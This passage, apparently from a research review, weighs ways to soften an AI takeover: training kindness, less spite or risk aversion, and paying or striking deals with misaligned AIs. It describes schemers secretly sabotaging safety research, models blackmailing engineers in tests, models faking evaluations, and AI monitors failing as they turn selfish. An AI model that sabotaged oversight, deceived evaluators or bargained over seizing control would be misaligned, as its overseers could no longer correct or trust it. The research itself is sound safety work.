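Greenblatt's estimate of survival depends mostly on an 85% chance that the AI has some motive, even a small one, to keep people alive. On his figures, raising that chance by ten points would protect most people from industrial expansion in about another 8.5% of takeovers. The takeover itself would still kill about a fifth of them, so *f* would rise by about 7 points. On the present-people view with *v* at 0.8, that rise is worth as much as cutting takeover risk by 3 or 4 points.

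Training for kindness might add much less, because Greenblatt expects much of an AI's motive to spare humans to come from trade with distant civilisations. In the discussion of his notes, he put the chance that an AI is slightly kind at roughly 50%. If the two motives are independent, trade has to provide one 70% of the time for the total to reach 85%. Raising the chance of kindness from 50% to 60% would then raise the total only to 88%, which is worth as much as cutting takeover risk by about 1 percentage point. Someone who finds such trade implausible has more reason to work on kindness than Greenblatt does.

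### Finnveden's two questions

Lukas Finnveden, who was at Open Philanthropy, set out this kind of work in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). He imagines that alignment has failed and that nobody has kept misaligned AIs out of powerful positions. He asks which properties people would want those AIs to have, and how anyone could realistically have influenced those properties with methods too weak to make the AIs safe.

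He answers the second question by suggesting that some traits may be easier to produce than obedience. Corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct an AI or shut it down, may be very unnatural in a capable system that pursues goals, but that would not make it equally hard to produce an AI without spite. Finnveden is more sceptical about giving AIs a large part of human values, because he thinks those values are so complex that a method able to convey them could probably also make the AI safe.

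### How each trait would help

It would help most directly if the AI cared somewhat about humans getting what they want, as they themselves judge it. An AI that only wanted people to be calm or healthy might make them so in ways they would hate.

Finnveden thinks an AI with enough of this concern might give people a "small utopia" and use most of the universe for its own ends. He expects that the AI could use few resources to watch people and stop them from building a rival, without interfering too much with their happiness. This outcome resembles the free Earth that scored 0.5 to 0.8 on the present-people view, though someone who values self-government would place it near the bottom of that range because the surveillance would be permanent.

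Spite would make a failure of alignment worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a preference, held for its own sake, for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hostility to one group. A spiteful AI would be more willing to risk a war that left everyone worse off, and it might deliberately create suffering.

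Training could produce spite by accident, because an AI known to be spiteful makes more credible threats and because harming others leads directly to high scores in some training environments. Finnveden finds it plausible that training only on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, makes spite more likely. Spite could also come from human ideas of justice, since many people value punishment for its own sake. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a list of neglected projects, gives what it describes as a cherry-picked example, in which GPT-4 recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for a resurrected Hitler.

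To give an AI diminishing returns to resources, Forethought recommends aiming for a curve called constant absolute risk aversion, on which wealth *w* in dollars is worth

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*).

With *α* at 0.01, $1,000 already gives the AI 99.995% of the maximum value it could get from wealth. Gaining all the galaxies in reach would add less than 0.005% of that maximum. If the AI also valued human survival at a fixed 0.01% of the maximum, it would not kill everyone to gain those galaxies.

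Diminishing returns remove an AI's motive to kill people for resources, but it might still kill them as a precaution, as Byrnes warned. If leaving people alive carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything, sparing them would mean an expected loss of 0.001 of the total, ten times the value the AI placed on them. Diminishing returns also discourage an AI from gambling on a takeover and make it easier to bargain with. Forethought concedes that an AI nearly certain of winning would rebel anyway. In that case, the main remaining benefit is the effect on how the AI treats people afterwards.

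The last group of traits concerns cooperation with others of similar power. Soon after AIs escape control, humans might still have some chance of winning a fight, and both sides could gain by avoiding one. The AIs might later meet aliens or rival AIs, some of which might share human values. Finnveden suggests that an AI's decision theory, its way of choosing between actions, could matter in these situations. An AI that treats its choices as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will do might cooperate because that would suggest they were cooperating too. An AI that considers only what its choices cause would not have that reason.

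*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* also discusses "fussiness", roughly how hard an AI's preferences are to satisfy. Reducing fussiness does not always make cooperation easier. An AI that cares only about its immediate surroundings may not mind what others do far away, but it is hard to trade with because distant parties have little to offer it.

### Treating AIs well

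People could also try to give an AI a reason to like them. Finnveden suggests that an AI that had picked up some sense of justice could be better disposed towards humans if they had protected digital minds than if they had been indifferent to them.

Bad treatment might also turn a moderate AI into an enemy. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* gives the example of an AI that wants only a little computing power to run train simulations and to stop dealing with human requests. People would presumably be happy to grant this in return for honesty about its goals. But if the AI doubts that people would react well to learning it was misaligned, it may decide that helping to overthrow them is safer.

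The same list calls the arguments for large consequences "highly speculative". An AI indifferent to fairness would feel no gratitude, and one that cared about fairness might remember the bad treatment better than the good. It might also judge humans by how they treat animals. The case for good treatment is stronger if the AIs can be harmed, because it does not then depend on their returning the favour.

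### Finding out which traits training can change

Finnveden proposes studying what shapes the "personalities" of language models. Researchers would vary the training data, the training method and the prompts, then measure which traits appear. They could compare models that learn by imitating examples with models that learn from rewards, or remove particular examples from the training data and see what changes.

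His other suggestions are about working out what a trait consists of. A model might behave differently when it is asked what is right, asked for advice, or put in a position to act. Dilemmas in which niceness, cooperativeness and integrity would lead to different actions would show which of these the model had learned. To study spite, researchers could compare models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also played games where everyone could gain.

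Any trait also has to carry over to situations unlike those in training, because training can't reproduce a world where humans have lost control. Finnveden thinks small adjustments to a finished model are more likely to produce a fix that works only in cases like the ones tested. A trait that appears after a large change, such as different pretraining text, is somewhat more likely to carry over to new situations. As a last resort, a company could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one with the best traits. He calls this a "hail-mary effort" that would always be quite likely to fail, partly because the models might detect what the tests were for and fake the results.

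The same research could help with ordinary alignment by revealing training methods that reliably produce corrigible AIs. Finnveden estimates that the chance of influencing several other valuable traits makes the research about 3 times as exciting as it would be for corrigibility alone, not 100 times. He makes an exception for people who think corrigibility is much less likely or much less desirable than the other traits.

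### What experiments have found

Some training changes a model's behavior much more broadly than intended. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

To measure misalignment more carefully, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets known to cause it. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. A score of 0 means the training changed nothing, and 1 means the model behaved as badly as the test could record. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

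| Model | All eight behaviours | Anti-human sentiment | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Size did not explain the differences. For twelve of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained the models on good answers to the same prompts. Those versions scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the change. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points of ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8's result may reflect its unusual design, since the training method left much of the model unchanged. Each model had only one training run per dataset, and other language models did the scoring.

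The column on anti-human sentiment is the most relevant for someone hoping to influence an AI's attitude to humans. It shows that narrow training can change this attitude by accident, and that the same data can affect one model strongly and another hardly at all. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that both the damage and its repair depended heavily on superficial features of the data. The apparently rapid repair mostly vanished once they controlled for answer length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how well it behaved afterwards. If that holds up, developers might be able to identify vulnerable models in advance.

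Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research when a fictional scenario gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such tests. Training on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the training examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

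Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice did as well as that larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text, though their content was quite different. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later training with rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models given identical alignment training adopted different values because they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

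These results fit Finnveden's guess that broad changes carry over to new situations better than training narrowly on the test. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on the character "Claude", and without that character the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from pretraining text, including science fiction. An AI that has just seized power may also no longer be acting as the character its developers trained. Pretraining text, which shapes the model before it has any such character, could therefore matter a great deal, and it is the subject of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

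Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to produce one of the traits on Finnveden's list. They wrote a description of an AI with diminishing returns to resources, using the curve Forethought recommends. Such an AI takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. They then trained a copy of the model that was not shown the description, using grades from a copy that was, until the first copy behaved as if it had the description too. The training used 960 open-ended situations and none of the multiple-choice gambles in the main test.

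The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models. When they changed the form of the test, such as by hiding the decision inside a longer task, the best versions of the Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the multiple-choice gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. Direct training worked as well or better on the Gemma models. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down good bets. The trait carried over only weakly from money to decisions about saving lives.

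All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This complicates mitigation, because Greenblatt gives impatience as one reason a small motive to spare people might fail. But impatient AIs also have less reason to take over.

An earlier experiment tested how far this trait carries over when the stakes rise. It trained a small Qwen model only on prizes of up to $100, then offered it toy versions of rebellion worth more than the whole world economy. The model chose the cooperative option about 70% of the time, up from about 2%. This effect is surprisingly large, but the model still chose rebellion in nearly a third of cases, so it isn't safe.

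None of these models had real power, and the prizes existed only as words in a prompt. The experiments show that developers can change a model's dispositions without training it on every situation, but that they cannot yet predict how far a change will spread. The experiments do not show that a trait would survive in an AI that could rewrite its own values. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI remains an unsolved problem, and that their tests cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations.

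### Whether anyone who could do this could also align the AI

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, another sceptic said that alignment would be "90% solved" if people had good reason to expect an AI to respect the preferences of existing beings, because they would only have to strengthen a trait the AI already had.

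This objection combines the difficulty of making an AI care about the right thing with the difficulty of making it care enough. The sceptics are right that a small utopia requires the AI to care about the right thing, because an AI that cares slightly about what people want must have much the same idea of "what people want" as an aligned one. But an aligned AI must also put that concern above its other goals in every situation, while an AI that spares humanity may need only a billionth as much of it. Humans often have weak concerns they cannot simply strengthen, as with the many people who feel sorry for factory-farmed animals but still eat them.

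Greenblatt replies that a small preference of this kind is reasonably likely to appear by default, even if companies do only the alignment work that is commercially useful. If he is right, the objection fails, but extra training would also add less.

The objection is weaker against traits that do not require understanding humans. A reader of Forethought's proposal said it would be odd to know how to make a superintelligence want paperclips in a risk-averse way, but not how to stop it wanting to fill the universe with them. Forethought argues that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. A gamble has known odds and prizes, so a developer can check whether the AI chose as intended. It is harder to check whether an answer was good for humanity. Another reader observed that people might know how to put preferences into an AI and still choose bad ones without realising it.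 Forethought claims only that success is likely enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

Both kinds of training may also fail together, since takeovers happen mostly in worlds where training worked badly. Suppose a project to make AIs kinder raises the chance that humans survive a takeover by ten percentage points on average, but by only two in the worlds where a takeover happens. On the present-people view, the project is then as valuable as cutting takeover risk by about 1 point, instead of 5. Researchers should therefore prefer traits that appear across many models and training methods, including careless methods.

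### When slight concern gains people nothing

An AI that placed only a small fixed value on humans could choose another galaxy over them every time. A reader of Greenblatt's notes compared this to buying fruit. Unless they want variety, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches every time instead of spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

The reader added that a weak preference could also fade over a long plan. A model asked once might choose to preserve Earth half the time. If preserving Earth took ten separate decisions, each with the same 50% chance, the model would succeed only about 0.1% of the time.

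Greenblatt replied that by "slight caring" he meant being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however rich one becomes. He said that even people who try to maximise total welfare probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader agreed that many people and committees behave this way, but doubted that an AI trained with rewards would.

Both describe possible minds. Experiments could help show which one training will produce, but arguments about the word "caring" can't settle it. A researcher could ask a model to divide larger and larger sums between its own project and the interests of bystanders. If the bystanders' share stays at 1% as the sum grows, the model has Greenblatt's kind of concern, and if they get a fixed amount and then nothing more, it has the other kind.

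### Concern that goes wrong

If small motives do affect what an AI does, the bad ones may matter as much as the good ones. The same reader suggested that training might, for example, leave an AI wanting to grow the economy enormously, fill Earth with intelligent life, maximise obedience to the law, or create lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant. None of these goals requires today's humans to survive, and several would be easier to achieve without them.

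Greenblatt had allowed for this by estimating an 8% chance that AIs who want to kill people cause many deaths. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less peculiar. He also believes that respecting the preferences of existing beings is a fairly natural motive, since humans have it. Another commenter tested that claim by imagining a planet of intelligent aliens whose moral code required them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. A supply of paperclips elsewhere would not persuade the aliens to stop, and the commenter predicted that a large faction of humans would demand intervention by force. An AI that learned from humans to respect others' preferences might also learn to make exceptions like this one.

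A near miss, in which alignment almost succeeds, could be worse than total failure. The clearest case is a sign flip, where an AI understands human values well but pursues the opposite. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* gives the example of a user who tells an obedient AI never to do anything that humanity would approve of, when the user meant "disapprove of". It also mentions a sign flip that happened while OpenAI was training GPT-2. But someone would probably notice such an obvious fault before the AI was released, and today's training does not write values into a model as a formula with a plus or minus sign. A mistake in a five-page set of instructions for a company's AI is easier to imagine. The paper suggests having a language model check such instructions automatically.

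An AI whose concern for people is slightly wrong is a more likely danger than one whose concern is exactly reversed, because it might keep people alive and treat them badly. Suppose training makes humanity survive in some futures where it would otherwise have gone extinct. Most of these futures score 0.6, but in a few the AI mistreats people, and those score −5. The training does more good than harm only if the AI mistreats people in less than about 11% of these futures. A reader with a suffering-focused view who scores mistreatment at −46 would want that share to be below 1.3%.

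Traits that don't involve humans are safer in this respect. If training for diminishing returns fails, the AI's attitude to people is probably no worse than before. Reducing spite also protects people in the futures where they survive, which makes it a higher priority than instilling concern for humans if the main goal is to prevent suffering.

Even so, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* judges work to reduce spite only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". Misaligned rivals might offer worse deals to an aligned AI that seemed less spiteful, though the Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be small. Developers would also have to teach AIs to deter attacks without teaching them to enjoy revenge.

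### How much of this is ordinary alignment work

Much of the training that could make a failure of alignment less bad for humans is also ordinary alignment work. Anthropic trained Claude on ethical advice and stories about kind AIs to make it behave well under human control, and such training is also the most obvious way to leave some concern for people in an AI that escapes that control. Research on how traits generalise serves both purposes. Taken literally, Finnveden's estimate means that about a third of the value of this research comes from ordinary alignment and two-thirds from the other traits.

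Those two-thirds are worth much less to someone with a long-term view, who gains almost nothing from a small utopia. They might still value an AI that would treat aliens well, or one with diminishing returns to resources, which would be less likely to attempt a takeover. Someone with a present-people view has more reason to fund work that alignment researchers would not do anyway, such as testing models for spite, checking whether their concern for others grows in proportion to their wealth, and seeing how they behave when they stop acting as the assistant.

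Some of this should be fairly easy. *Open Character Training* (2025) used only about 6 million tokens of text for each model and character. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* expects little resistance to making AIs risk-averse, because most people like the idea even if they would not make it a priority. However, developers should avoid training on the tests. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios close to their own test, its score improved but its behaviour in a separate audit did not. If a company did the same with a test for spite, its AI could pass the test and still be spiteful.

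## Making deals with AIs before control is lost

People who cannot train an AI to care about them could still offer it one of two kinds of deal. In a cooperation deal, humans keep control and give a misaligned AI something it wants in return for helping them stay in control, for example by admitting that it is misaligned. In a surrender deal, humans let an AI take power in return for its promise to give them a share of the future.

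The two deals differ in who has to act first. In a cooperation deal, the AI does its part while humans are still in charge, and they reward it after checking its work, so the AI has to trust them. In a surrender deal, humans give up their power first and have to trust the AI to keep its side of the deal when nobody can force it to, even though it may have changed by then.

A cooperation deal is prevention, because it lowers *p*. A surrender deal gives up on prevention in the hope of a higher *s* and *v*. (On Greenblatt's 2025 definition, a surrender would count as a takeover only if the AI broke its word.)

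### Paying an AI to help humans stay in control

An AI too weak to seize power might still help a stronger one do so later. It has little reason to help humans, because if it admitted having its own goals, its developers would probably retrain it or shut it down. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes two rewards to give it a reason. An AI that disclosed its misalignment would get something almost at once, such as computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cared about. An AI that helped humans when it could have helped other AIs would get a much larger reward later, after humans had solved alignment and could check what it had done. The early reward would appeal to AIs with short-term goals, and the later one to AIs willing to wait.

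Ordinary training could not replace the payment for disclosure. If developers rewarded an AI for saying that it was misaligned, it would learn to say so whether or not it was true.

The proposal suggests a disclosure might be worth tens of thousands of dollars or more. The later reward is harder to set. Under one possible rule, an AI that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point would get 1% of all future resources. The proposal favours a looser promise to pay enough that the AI is comfortably better off for cooperating, as long as humans are better off too.

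Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025, applies the idea to schemers, misaligned AIs that hide their aims and pursue them strategically. It opens with a story set in March 2028. A company's AI wants power but knows it is too weak to win it, so it mostly does its job while secretly sabotaging some safety research, and nobody finds out. In December the company deploys a more capable AI, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over. A deal with the earlier AI might have revealed the danger in time.

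Under Redwood's proposal, the company would donate the AI's payment to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI might demonstrate its misalignment, report security flaws, give good research advice and stop sabotaging safety work.

Redwood expects such offers to work best on AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. An AI like that will soon be obsolete, and its successor may have entirely different goals. It can't negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet. It could try to make the next model share its goals, but its developers, who had far more freedom to work, have just failed to make it share theirs. Redwood tentatively compares the AI to someone in a besieged city who considers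 betraying it in the hope that the conquerors will reward them, a strategy that has had mixed results.

An AI can take part in a deal without having feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only have to "act like they're able to make deals". But an AI might accept an offer in one conversation and ignore it in the next, or accept even though it had never schemed. Redwood would therefore pay only AIs that really were scheming and could help.

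### What a 20% chance of takeover would cost to buy off

*Agenda*, a plan for the institutions such trades would need, imagines an AI with a 20% chance of taking over the world. The AI offers not to try if its developers agree not to delete it, and proposes an 80/20 split of the future. The developers then reveal defences it did not know about, which cut its chance to perhaps 5%, and the split shifts to match.

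A price of 20% assumes that the AI has linear returns to resources. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, trying is worth 20% of everything to it, and it will settle only for more than that. An AI with diminishing returns is far cheaper. On the curve Forethought recommends, with *α* at 0.01, a successful takeover is worth almost exactly 1, so a 20% chance of one is worth 0.2. A certain payment of *x* dollars is worth 1 − e^(−0.01*x*), which reaches 0.2 when

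*x* = −100 × ln(0.8) ≈ 22.

So the AI would give up its chance at the universe for a little over $22. If it doubts that humans will pay, it will want more:

| Chance the AI gives to being paid | Price with linear returns | Price with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% of everything | $22 |
| 50% | 40% of everything | $51 |
| 21% | 95% of everything | $304 |
| 20% or less | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

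To accept a deal, any AI must think it is more likely to receive what it was promised than to succeed in taking control. For an AI with diminishing returns to resources, the chance that the deal is honored matters much more than the size of the offer.

Nobody knows how quickly a real AI's returns would diminish. Forethought also considers an *α* 10,000 times smaller, which would raise these prices to between about $220,000 and $3 million, still affordable for a large company. It recommends paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum in case developers have misjudged the AI. But a very risk-averse AI might steal $10 that it was almost sure to get away with instead of working for a larger but less certain wage.

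An AI with linear returns can also be worth paying if it cannot win by itself. Let *h* be the chance that humans stay in control if the AI works against them, and *d* the amount by which its cooperation would raise that chance. If the AI values its compensation at *c* and a takeover by other AIs at *T*, then according to the compensation proposal it will cooperate when

*hc* > *d*(*T* − *c*).

Suppose the AI's cooperation would cut takeover risk from 40% to 35%, so *h* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.05. The AI would then want compensation worth at least a thirteenth of *T*, which is 7.7% of the future if it would be as happy with another AI's takeover as with owning everything itself. People with a linear, long-term view would give up at most 7.7%, because a 65% chance of keeping the remaining 92.3% is worth the same to them as a 60% chance of keeping everything. Neither side would therefore gain from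 a deal.

But if later AIs want different things, their takeover might be worth only a tenth as much to this one. It would then accept 0.77%, and any deal between 0.77% and 7.7% would leave both sides better off. The proposal therefore also recommends cheap changes to training that give successive generations of AIs different initial goals. Distrust can eliminate this range of deals, because an AI that saw only a one-in-ten chance of the deal being honored would ask for ten times as much, or 7.7%.

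### Whether an AI could trust human promises

Developers control most of what an AI sees, and people routinely lie to AIs in tests. An AI might therefore suspect that an offer is fake or that somebody has tampered with its judgement, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out. Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* says an AI might also fear giving up evidence about its alignment and then discovering that the offer was only an experiment. He proposes that companies publish a policy on when they will be honest with AIs. He thinks deceptive experiments are too useful for studying alignment to stop altogether, but companies could avoid deceiving AIs about the kinds of deals they may one day want to make with them.

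A capable AI might be able to judge some offers for itself. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that an AI good enough to do AI research will probably know how hard it is to deceive an AI. If faking the evidence for an offer would take more resources than honouring it, the AI can conclude that the offer is probably real. This works only while some evidence remains hard to fake, and according to the post, researchers can already implant plausible false beliefs in models fairly well.

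Even an AI that believed the offer might fear losing the money afterwards. It is not a legal person and cannot sue, and few people would protest if a company emptied its account. Quick, irreversible payments are therefore more convincing than promises about the distant future. The risk is also one reason to use a foundation, since the AI then relies on the trustees instead of the company. Large promises also raise a problem of authority, because no company, and arguably nobody now alive, can commit a fifth of the universe in the way a company can pay $22.

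The compensation proposal makes a more optimistic case for later payments. If humans win, many of those who made the promises will still be alive to keep them, and payments that are generous by today's standards will be extremely cheap. That seems plausible, though an AI might reasonably wonder how willing the winners would be to spend money on goals they don't share.

Deals with AIs could fail because of timing even if both sides trust each other. If AI progress is very fast, AIs may go almost directly from being so weak that developers don't need a deal to being so strong that no credible offer would satisfy them.

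### Why a superintelligence might break its word

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a surrender deal with a young AI that humans could still shut down and that is indifferent to what they want. Humans would let the AI grow into a superintelligence, and in exchange it would agree to use a significant fraction of the universe for a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should refuse.

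Their first reason is that the AI would lack a human sense of honour. People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, and Yudkowsky and Soares put this down to a shortcut in evolution. A good reputation pays off only in the distant future, and natural selection has trouble favouring genes that make people honest only when their reputation is at stake. It was easier for people to evolve a general dislike of cheating. Training is unlikely to stumble on the same shortcut. Human honour also tends to fail when one side is much stronger, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist. (The pair acknowledge that some rulers have rewarded even foreign supporters generously.)

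The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its side of the deal, because nobody could punish it for breaking it. It would have one if it suspected it was in one of the simulations Matolcsi describes.

Yudkowsky and Soares then consider the most tempting case for a deal, in which a company and its AI both know that a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them. An honest agreement would help both, but even if the AI could bind itself to one, humans could not tell it from an AI that was lying or mistaken about itself.

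They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart should buy only if the chance that the car works is above 80%. The buyer can't rely on the overall share of working cars to estimate that chance, because a dishonest dealer who spots a gullible buyer will bring out a broken one. Needing a car desperately doesn't improve the odds that it works.

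To show that it would keep its promise, the AI could offer people tools for inspecting its mind. But an AI that wasn't very clever might be wrong about what it would become, and a very clever one could probably fool the people inspecting it. Even a sincere promise might not bind the superintelligence that the AI grew into.

MIRI researchers have shown how parties that understand each other better could make binding promises. They wrote programs that could read each other's code, including one called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Superintelligences might make deals with one another in a similar way, but humans cannot understand an AI's mind well enough to take part.

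This is a strong case against surrender deals, but most of it does not apply to cooperation deals, in which humans fulfill their side last. It does apply if humans want an AI to promise not to attack later, as they might, because they could not check whether it would keep that promise until the danger had passed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans should keep their word to AIs. They object even to users promising ChatGPT money for a better answer without meaning to pay.

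### How much trust a surrender would need

The formula for the value at stake shows how likely an AI must be to keep its word before surrender makes sense. Let *k* be that chance, and let *g* be the value of the future it promises. If a broken promise is no better or worse than any other takeover, surrendering beats holding on when

*k* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *sv*) / (*g* − *sv*).

The table shows this for two readers. One has a present-people view, on which an ordinary takeover scores 0.4 (*f* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.8), and is offered a life worth 0.9. The other has a long-term view with linear returns and is offered a tenth of everything.

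| Chance of takeover without a deal | Trust needed, present people | Trust needed, long-term |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72% | No amount is enough |
| 95% | 6% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.12% | 1% |

Surrender therefore looks reasonable only to someone who is almost sure of defeat, and an AI that wanted people to surrender would have a motive to convince them that defeat was certain.

*Agenda* describes an AI that has a 99.9% chance of winning and offers to leave humans 0.1% of the reachable universe. The post calls this vastly better than fighting. That is true on the present-people view, because 0.1% of the universe would be enormous wealth for 8 billion people. But if value is linear in resources, a certain 0.1% is worth the same as a 0.1% chance of everything, so the deal would gain nothing even if the AI were honest.

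### Looking for an honourable AI

Developers might try to build an AI that keeps its promises. This seems like a less demanding training goal than full alignment, because people can keep their word to strangers whose values they do not share. The AI would have to understand what it had agreed to, but need not share human goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might keep deals if training had taught it to talk like an honourable person, but they expect this to stop as the AI becomes superintelligent. They compare a taste for keeping deals to human appetites, which evolved to keep people fed but led them to ice cream. They think the AI's taste would drift in the same way, toward something that does humans no good.

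Developers would also have to identify the honourable AIs. Suppose 1 in 20 candidates would keep its word even as a superintelligence, and a test passes 95% of those and 10% of the rest. Only a third of the AIs that pass would be honourable. On the present-people view, that would be enough to justify surrender if the risk of takeover were 95%, but far too little if it were 40%. At 40%, 72% of the AIs that pass would need to be honourable, so the test could pass no more than about 2% of the AIs that would break their word, all of which would have every reason to appear honourable.

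### AIs that profit from living humans

An AI might also treat humans tolerably because it gained from them, without any promise at all. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants the zinc that people own. It behaves differently as humans lose power:

- If governments can punish theft, and punishing it is less costly to them than putting up with it, the AI buys the zinc.
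- If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only part of what they have, so that they stay.
- If people cannot escape, a patient AI taxes them and leaves them enough to keep producing.

The worst outcome requires all three protections to fail: humans can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance if they refused to produce more than they needed to live on.

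A patient AI may gain more by taxing people than by stealing everything they have. Suppose stealing everything gains the AI 100 this year but only 10 in every later year, because people stop producing a surplus, while taxing them gains it 40 every year. The AI will tax if it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's, since (100 − 40)/(100 − 10) = 2/3. Thompson concludes that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire. This is a concern for risk-aversion training, which also made models prefer immediate rewards in Dhoot and colleagues' experiment.

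The model's weakest point is its assumption that the AI wants what humans produce. If robots could use the same land to earn the AI 50 a year once the people were gone, stealing would gain it 100 now and 50 a year afterwards. The AI would then not prefer a tax of 40, however patient it was. Thompson expects the AI to leave mundane work to humans because it has better uses for its own time, but Yudkowsky answered this argument from comparative advantage with the example of the horses. Thompson also suggests that if an AI does not need people's goods, they could pay it to limit the harm it does them, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

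Success could also leave people in a grim position. Thompson says the same logic applies to slavery, where the AI would feed, educate and care for people to the extent that this increased what it could take from them. Keeping people alive this way would raise *s*, but they would not govern themselves and might have little else of value.

Competition between AIs could also work against the generous ones. Mohseni models AIs that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An AI that leaves humans a tenth of its resources, whether from kindness or because of a promise, grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. The selfish AIs spread unless their chance of being caught, multiplied by the fraction of resources they then lose, is more than a tenth. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 30% of their resources, the expected loss is 15% and the generous AIs spread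 instead. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch fewer selfish AIs as more of the monitors become selfish. With these numbers, the selfish AIs displace the generous ones once they make up more than a third of the population.

### Giving AIs property and contracts

Under current law, an AI cannot own anything or enforce an agreement. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this leaves humans and human-level misaligned AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect. They would instead let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and either side would lose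 future trades by attacking.

Suppose an AI gains 1 unit of value a year from trade and values each year at 95% of the one before. Peace is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units to it. If a successful attack would be worth 50 units and a failed one nothing, the AI stays peaceful as long as its chance of winning is below 40%. Without enforceable rights, it could not count on receiving the 20 units, so a much smaller chance of winning would tempt it to attack.

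On these numbers, the proposal also stops working once the AI's chance of winning passes 40%. That happens as the AI grows stronger, and its property may be what made it stronger. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses this worry about a plan to let AIs hold assets through a new kind of company. An AI might behave well for years and then turn on people once it was rich enough. The paper's reply is that misaligned AIs would want resources anyway and would otherwise gather them in secret, whereas courts could monitor such a company and confiscate its assets.

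This reply creates a problem for Salib and Goldstein. If courts can easily confiscate an AI's property, the AI can't count on keeping it as much and has less reason to stay peaceful. But an AI whose property is hard to confiscate may lawfully grow rich enough to take over. Such rights therefore seem most useful for AIs that are capable enough to trade but much weaker than the institutions around them. The rights would also raise *p* under the broad definition of takeover, which includes AIs that gain power legally.

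### When an offer makes a takeover more likely

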